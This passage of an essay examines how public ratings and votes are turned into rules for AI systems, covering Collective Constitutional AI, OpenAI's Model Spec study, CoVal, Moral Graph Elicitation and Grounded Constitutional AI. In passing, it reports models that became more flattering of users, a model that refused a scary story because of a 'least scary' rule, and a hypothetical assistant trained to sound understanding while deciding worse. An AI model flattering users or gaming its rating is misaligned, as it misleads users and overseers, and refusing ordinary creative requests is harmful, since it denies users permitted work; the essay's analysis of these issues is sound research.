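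To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts from a set of 140. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering more often, on 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for CoVal-core.

The two results are compatible because people disagree with one another. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer the more popular response. A score that picks the popular response 75% of the time will then match an individual's choice this often:

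0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

Hitzig and colleagues plot the accuracy of the scores alongside the agreement between raters, which is how often two people who compared the same responses picked the same winner. In this example, agreement would be 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58, so a score with 60% accuracy would predict a person's choice about as well as another participant's choice does. At best, a score would always favour the popular response and be right 70% of the time.

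The way the researchers produced the three responses probably made the test easier. The first was the crowd's favourite from the first study. A language model produced the second by rewriting that favourite up to three times to satisfy more of the criteria, and the third by rewriting it the same number of times for general helpfulness and clarity. So in two of the three possible comparisons, one response had the advantage of a rewrite based on the criteria. If the scores matched the crowd's choice in 87.5% of those comparisons and did no better than chance in the remaining one, they would still be right 75% of the time overall.

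The four responses in the first study were a harder test because the researchers had generated most of them to represent different views of the ideal answer. The full scores matched the crowd's ordering for 61% of pairs, and the CoVal-core scores for 58%. Both figures are lower than in the later test, even though the criteria came from the same people who ranked the responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare, but the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well the ratings predict choices between responses that favour different values.

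CoVal's ratings also differ from the company's in that they show how important people think a criterion is for a particular prompt, whereas the company asks how far people agree with statements and infers a general value from their answers. The same person may want both sides of the debate about basic income but a firm refusal when a user asks for help forging adoption papers. CoVal therefore supports asking patients directly about the bedroom camera to learn what they think of it, but it doesn't test whether a general safety score would predict their answer.

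The ratings themselves also did not require people to choose between criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants on average favoured both leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it and including relevant Islamic context. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports on the original study, acknowledges that participants judged differences in behaviour without weighing trade-offs between principles.

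### Does a rating have to predict every choice?

One could object that these tests are too strict, because concern for safety might influence many decisions a little without settling any one of them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that one value can motivate different actions. A parent who puts family first might turn down a promotion to spend time with the children, or accept it to provide for them.

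Park and colleagues had 121 people complete Schwartz's 21 portraits and then read advice from three AI advisers on eight dilemmas. They used each person's scores to work out which option that person's values favoured. When participants chose which adviser to ask, 40% of the time they picked the one that argued from their values but recommended the opposite option, more often than either of the others. Participants may have wanted a challenge from an adviser that argued from their priorities. But some may have preferred that option themselves, which the study leaves open because it did not use the scores to predict participants' own decisions.

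The objection also has a statistical basis. Suppose a patient's safety score correlates at only 0.2 with whether she chooses protection in any one scenario, and choices in different scenarios correlate with one another at 0.1. The score's correlation with her average choice over n scenarios is:

0.2 × √n / √(1 + 0.1 × (n − 1))

For 20 scenarios this is 0.53. Even if a score barely predicts whether Maya wants the camera on at noon, it could still be a fair guide to how protective she wants the assistant to be overall.

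This is a good defence of ratings as descriptions of people, but it is less help to the company in writing a rule, because the assistant has to decide about one camera in one bedroom. The right choice there depends on how much safety and privacy are at stake. The defence would also be weak if the scores predicted neither single choices nor the average over many, since the company would then have little reason to believe that they measured patients' priorities.

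Choices aren't perfect evidence of values either. The models that Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM ratings were more popular than the original model, but also more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers warn that people may reward this behaviour in a short conversation but be harmed by it over time. When someone says that honesty matters most but picks the flattering answer, the statement may be better evidence of what they value.

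The company could test its scores by asking patients to choose between safety and privacy in 20 scenarios that vary how much of each is at stake. It should first predict each choice from the scenario alone, then add the patient's safety and privacy scores and see whether the predictions become more accurate for patients it did not use to build them. Some months later, it could check whether the same scores predict which patients have switched off the bedroom camera.

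## From ratings to rules an AI is trained to follow

Developers have already trained AI systems on rules that members of the public voted for. These projects show how the last step of the inference works in practice and how problems with ratings can end up in the finished rules.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 principles that came out of it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how they got there:

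1. **Recruiting.** They chose 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Everyone had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.
2. **Voting.** Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not put into effect, 275 statements remained.
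3. **Grouping.** Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted.
4. **Selecting.** For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.
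5. **Rewriting.** They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, most of which begin "Choose the response that".
6. **Training.** They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. In this method, an AI model compares possible responses in the light of the principles, and its choices become training data. Everything else about the two models was the same.

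The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful. Raters judged the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, though the difference was barely significant. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age and disability. The constitutions probably caused the difference in bias, since the models were otherwise the same. But the study compared one public list with one company list, so it doesn't show that public involvement mattered. Anthropic's staff might have got the same result by writing 75 similar principles themselves.

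Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. Some answers suggest that it did, with odd results. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary," and the model trained on it declined when asked for a very scary story about death. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one.

People who want an AI not to be scary may well be thinking of threats or robots taking over, and have no objection to ghost stories. Rewriting the statements as rules also changed what people had endorsed. Participants voted on "AI should be respectful", which the researchers turned into "Choose the response that is most respectful". Ruth could agree with the first statement and still not want her assistant to choose the most respectful response when she is having a stroke.

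The selection method also favours statements that mention no conflict. The researchers left out a starting statement that put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare, because neither won enough support across the two groups. Under the constitution, responses should be honest, kind, helpful and private, but the model is left to resolve conflicts between these aims. Huang and colleagues say that such trade-offs need much more human input. A list chosen this way would give a company little help in deciding when safety should override privacy.

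### How habitual agreement can carry a rule over a threshold

Suppose Ruth's company adopts any rule that at least 60% of patients endorse. Only 55% support a rule that the assistant should lock the front door at nine every evening. But 15% of patients agree with whatever they read, and the other 85% answer according to their views. The share who agree will be:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.62

The company adopts the rule, although it should have failed. If the company shows the opposite statement to another random sample, habitual agreement raises the result for that too:

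0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53

The two shares add up to 115%. If the statements are exact opposites and nobody passes, the extra 15 points equal the share of patients who would agree with anything. The company can then remove them from the first result to get the true figure: (0.62 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 0.55.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement that the groups agree with equally needs 85% agreement in each group to score 0.723. If 15% of each group agreed with everything, 82% support among the rest would have been enough. However, the researchers took the top 95 ideas, and a habit of agreeing that raises every statement's score leaves most of the order unchanged. Taking the top of a ranking is therefore safer than a fixed threshold in this respect, although it always selects something, even when nothing has much support.

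The order would change more if the habit affected some statements more than others, which could happen with ideas that are hard to form an opinion on. For example, one principle is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and another is to choose the response that is "more convenient".

Huang and colleagues published the votes, so other researchers can look for signs that people agreed out of habit. They could count how many people agreed both that the common good should come first and that individual liberty should. They could also check whether the two opinion groups differ mainly in how often their members agreed, which would suggest that the software had partly sorted people by response style. Neither check would be conclusive. Each person voted on only a fraction of the statements, so few may have voted on both conflicting statements, and someone who agreed with nearly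 everything may have sincerely liked nearly everything. A new survey that randomly gave people either a statement or its negation would provide stronger evidence.

Chance may have mattered more than habit. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements and the two groups were equal in size, each statement received about 139 votes, or 70 from each group. A score near the cut-off would then have a margin of error of about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close enough to the cut-off that another sample of Americans could have produced a noticeably different constitution.

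### Comparing public judgements with OpenAI's rules

In August 2025, OpenAI compared public views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants' criteria later became the CoVal dataset. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their rankings, in their own language if they preferred.

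OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement may be weaker evidence about the Model Spec than it seems. As OpenAI points out, the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the document. The model might have ranked many responses as people do even without the document. OpenAI could test this by repeating the ranking with no Model Spec, or with one in which some rules are reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be evidence about the model's training, not about the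 rules.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns, generated new wording and kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the first method missed.

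OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and set some aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that one adopted change concerned political content. According to LLMBase, the proposals OpenAI did not adopt concerned political content tailored to individuals and erotica for consenting adults. Both fall in areas where public views differed most from the Model Spec. OpenAI explains that participants judged single answers, whereas its reviewers also had to consider risks such as mass manipulation.

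This design avoids several problems with agreement ratings. A ranking contains no statement to agree with, so acquiescence can't affect it. Participants also can't put every response at the top, the way Maya and Leon did with the company's statements. People judge actual answers instead of guessing what "respectful" would mean in practice, and their written reasons help show which value motivated a choice.

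Other problems remain. A person might rank the responses differently a month later, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Someone also has to infer a general rule from particular answers, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants. Suppose Ruth ranks a gentle answer about missed medicine above a blunt one. Her rule could be "be gentle", "be gentle about illness" or "don't blame the patient", and a researcher could infer the wrong one even if her ranking is sound.

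Hitzig and colleagues followed this work with the CoVal study, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes continued investment in public feedback.

### Training on the scores themselves

A developer could also skip the written rules and train a model to get high ratings. Hegemann and colleagues suggest two ways to do this with their scale of perceived value alignment. One is the reward model mentioned earlier, which would learn to predict users' answers. The other is to have an AI model read the conversation and fill in the questionnaire on the user's behalf. This would be cheaper, but nobody yet knows whether the model's answers would match the user's.

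They warn that in either case a system "may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand". The way they calculate the overall score shows how this could happen. It is the average of two parts, one for how well the system seems to understand the user and one for whether its actions suit the user. Suppose Ruth's assistant scores 3.0 for understanding and 4.0 for its actions. After training, it begins every reply with "I know how much your independence means to you", but makes slightly worse decisions:

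Before: (3.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.5

After: (4.6 + 3.6) / 2 = 4.1

The training has succeeded by its own measure, but Ruth is worse off. Reporting the two parts separately would expose the problem in this example, but a system could also learn to describe its actions so that they sound suitable. Hegemann and colleagues therefore want developers to combine the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. For Ruth, these could include how many falls the assistant missed and how often she reversed its decisions.

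They also recommend validating the scale again after using it in training. The existing evidence comes from systems that weren't trained to score well on it. Among those systems, the ones that sound understanding may also be understanding. Training on the score rewards any way of raising it, including sounding more understanding without being so, and the scale can therefore lose its validity during training.

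### Does endorsement give an AI a reason to act?

Suppose that the company has solved all these problems. Its argument would then run:

1. Most patients endorse the rule that the assistant should call an ambulance unasked.
2. The survey measured their endorsement validly.
3. Therefore, the assistant should follow the rule.

The first two steps are facts about patients and a survey, and the third is a claim about what ought to happen. To connect them, the company needs another premise, such as "An assistant should follow the rules that most of its users endorse, unless there is a stronger reason not to." Most of the dispute is about what counts as a stronger reason.

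**People may not know enough.** Patients might change their minds about the ambulance rule if they learned that nineteen in twenty calls would be false alarms. Some effects are also hard for one person to see. An answer that looks harmless in a single conversation could help manipulate an election if a model gives tailored versions of it to millions of people. Valid measurement doesn't solve this problem, because a survey can accurately record an opinion that is based on a mistake.

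The usual reply is that the company should inform people before asking them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of what a principle would lead a model to do and letting them discuss it together. But someone has to choose the examples, and a company that wants to sell more fall sensors has a motive to show a successful rescue and leave out a broken door.

**People may want something unjust.** Suppose 80% of patients agree that the assistant should secretly record everything care workers say in patients' homes. Even if those patients are well informed and sincere, their support would not make the recording fair to the care workers.

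**The survey may leave out people the rule affects.** The company asked patients, but its assistant also records care workers, visitors and relatives. Collective Constitutional AI excluded people who had not recently read about and discussed generative AI, although a chatbot can affect them too. The researchers reported that only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. The sample matched the population in age and income, but it couldn't represent people who were new to AI.

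**People disagree.** A majority can also outvote people who have much more at stake. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would gain 1 point each from a bedroom camera, and the other 30 would lose 5 points each:

70 × 1 − 30 × 5 = −80

The rule has 70% support but makes patients as a group worse off. Huang and colleagues multiplied the support in different opinion groups, which protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a group. If these 30 people were split evenly between two groups, support in each group would still be 70%.

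People can also use the same word but want different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the 1,500 PRISM participants' own descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. But some people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Other requests conflicted openly, with some people wanting an AI to behave like a human and others rejecting this.

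These percentages don't measure support, since a person who doesn't mention safety may still care about it. Two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). But the different meanings of "truthful" are a serious problem for any vote on rules, because nearly everyone could agree that "AI should be truthful" and then object to what a model trained on that rule does.

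Defenders of public input can accept much of this and still argue that participation makes the rules more legitimate. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for principles people widely regard as fair rather than for the one true moral theory. Huang and colleagues infer from this that people may accept rules they disagree with if the process that produced them was fair. They see their own method as one approach to such a process because every participant could express a view and vote.

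That is a good reason to give everyone an equal vote, but the researchers also decided who could take part, which statements to remove, where to set the cut-off and how to word the principles. They list these decisions openly, which lets others challenge them. Participants couldn't change them, however, just as the people in OpenAI's study had no vote on which proposals OpenAI adopted. The process is closer to consultation than to self-government, and a company shouldn't describe the result as the public's decision.

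Another defence is that nobody has a better claim than the public to choose the rules. If the public doesn't choose them, a few employees will, and they have their own interests and blind spots. This is a convincing argument against leaving the choice to employees alone, but rules can also come from other sources. Anthropic's constitution draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has an authority that a survey of 1,000 people lacks. Laws and professional codes can also limit what a majority may ask for, as they would for the care workers.

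Endorsement is a reason to adopt a rule. It is strongest when the people who endorse the rule are also the ones it burdens, and when they understand what the assistant will do. Ruth's wish to have her own recordings deleted every evening meets both conditions. Her wish to record her care worker doesn't meet the first, however firmly she holds it, because the burden falls on the care worker.

### Asking for reasons

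Some researchers think that a vote on statements is the wrong starting point. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that the statements in Collective Constitutional AI mix policies, goals and vague hopes. They doubt that two people who vote for the same statement must share a value. Their examples are not entirely fair, because they include "The AI should not give advice", which Huang and colleagues list among the statements that failed for lack of support. But the constitution contains other principles as vague as those they criticise.

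Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to in a choice because they matter in themselves. They tried it with 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each person picks one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews the person about what the answer should take into account. If the person offers a slogan, it asks about choices they have made themselves.
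3. The chatbot summarises the answers on a card, which the person can edit. One person's card for the abortion request might describe helping the girl to find people with more experience of life.
4. An AI model writes stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. Where most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network is the moral graph.

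The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if many other arrows point to the value it comes from. If one person supports B over A and another supports C over B, both judgements therefore count in favour of C, whereas a simple vote would treat them separately.

Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. When shown where their own value had ended up in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. The process also scored better on questions about legitimacy than two Polis votes the researchers ran for comparison.

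However, many of these results are also agreement ratings, with a 4 or 5 out of 5 counting as "agree". A habit of agreeing wouldn't easily explain why this process did better than Polis, but people may feel more positive after a chatbot spends 15 minutes asking about their deepest concerns, regardless of how the researchers use the answers.

The arrows raise a more serious problem. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed the model to write stories in which a character's change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, then asked people whether it was one, which encourages them to say yes. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. They could measure this by showing some people a story in which the same character changes in the opposite direction. If most people also approved of that change, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

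They also report that participants chose values from other requests about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time), and take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost any request for advice, which is the fault they find with constitutions.

*Beyond Preferences* presents another method, Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses reasons that people have already written. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and an annotator prefers the longer of two replies asking what this means. The annotator's written reason was that the other reply, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed dismissive. Without that reason, the choice could be mistaken for a preference for detail.

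A language model turns such reasons into general principles, groups similar ones and summarises each group. The method then scores each principle by how well it predicts people's choices:

correct predictions / (relevant choices + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator prevents a principle from scoring highly after a few lucky predictions, but it also penalises principles that rarely apply. For example, a principle about suicide that is relevant to ten choices and right every time would score 10/19, or 53%. A principle about clear wording that is right in 350 of 500 choices would score 350/509, or 69%.

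The method takes half of its principles from another source, the PRISM participants' general descriptions of how an AI should behave, partly because everyday choices provide little information about rare dangers. It groups these descriptions too, and favours the groups whose descriptions are closest in meaning, as measured by software. The paper calls this closeness a proxy for consensus, but it is a weak one, because descriptions like "AI should be truthful" would form a very tight group even though people mean different things by them.

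The researchers compared the result with a constitution derived from choices without reasons. Each had ten principles. Fifty people rated individual principles, as described earlier, and another 51 compared the two full lists.

| Question | Whole lists: people who favoured the grounded one, the other one, or neither | Single principles: average rating for the grounded list and the other list |
|---|---|---|
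| Personal preference | 41, 10, 0 | 4.44, 4.57 |
| Use for the US public | 40, 10, 1 | 4.39, 4.44 |
| Moral grounding | 43, 2, 6 | 3.90, 3.96 |

About 80% of participants preferred the grounded constitution as a whole, even though its principles scored slightly lower than the other list's when rated individually. These differences were not statistically significant, but on fairness the other list's principles scored significantly higher (4.33 against 4.08). A developer who relied on ratings of single principles would have had no reason to choose the constitution most participants preferred.

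*Beyond Preferences* concludes that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. One simple explanation is that a person who rates a single principle can't see what the list leaves out. A participant who preferred the grounded list noted that it was the only one that dealt with false or harmful information. The ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences.

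The comparison doesn't show that asking for reasons made the constitution better, because the grounded list also had the general descriptions from PRISM, which the other list lacked. When people mentioned safety, ethics or fairness in explaining their preference, they always preferred the grounded list, and these themes are much more common in the PRISM descriptions than in the reasons for choices. The researchers would need a third list, with reasons but no general descriptions, to separate the two effects.

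They also trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the grounded list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses, compared with 37% for the other model. Even so, they describe their constitutions as candidates that developers should check with the people affected before using them. The scoring doesn't involve asking people whether they support a principle, so a high score can't replace that check.

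### What a dataset should record

Most of the doubts about these projects come from missing data. A developer who publishes only an average rating for each statement leaves others unable to tell a settled view from a guess, or support from a habit of agreeing. The following records would make the main premises testable:

| What to record | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| The same person's answers to the same statements a month later | Whether people hold a stable view |
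| The same person's answers to a reworded statement | Whether the wording produced the answer |
| Answers to a statement and its opposite from randomly chosen halves of the sample | How much habitual agreement raised support |
| Several statements per value, with enough people in each group | Whether scores mean the same across groups |
| Choices in which the person has to give something up | Whether ratings predict priorities |
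| The person's reasons, in their own words | Whether the statement bears on the intended value |
| Every change between the original statement and the final rule | Whether people endorsed what the AI learned |

The data must link each person's answers under an anonymous code. Averages alone can't show that the same people agreed with two opposite statements, or that the patients who rated safety highest were the ones who refused the camera.

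Sample size matters too. In the front door example, agreement with the statement and its opposite added up to 115%. If 300 people answer each version, the margin of error on that total is about 8 points, so the company would detect the problem. With 50 people each, the margin is about 19 points, and the extra 15 points could be due to chance.

Comparisons between groups need similar numbers. Suppose two countries differ by 0.3 points on one statement, and ratings typically vary by one point between people. A standard test would miss the difference 36% of the time with 120 people per country, and 4% of the time with 300. Testing for scalar invariance is harder than comparing two averages, so 300 people per group is a sensible minimum for the company. Smaller differences or more complicated models would require more.

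Patients would tire and answer carelessly if they were asked every question. The company could give all patients the same core statements and a few choices, and randomly assign the reworded and repeated questions to some patients. It should decide who receives which questions before seeing any answers, and publish that plan with the data.

Finally, the dataset should include people's reactions to how the finished rule works in practice. The company could show patients the rule it derived from their answers and five things the assistant did because of it, then ask whether this is what they meant. If Anthropic had shown its participants the refused ghost story, they could have said whether they meant "least scary" to cover it.
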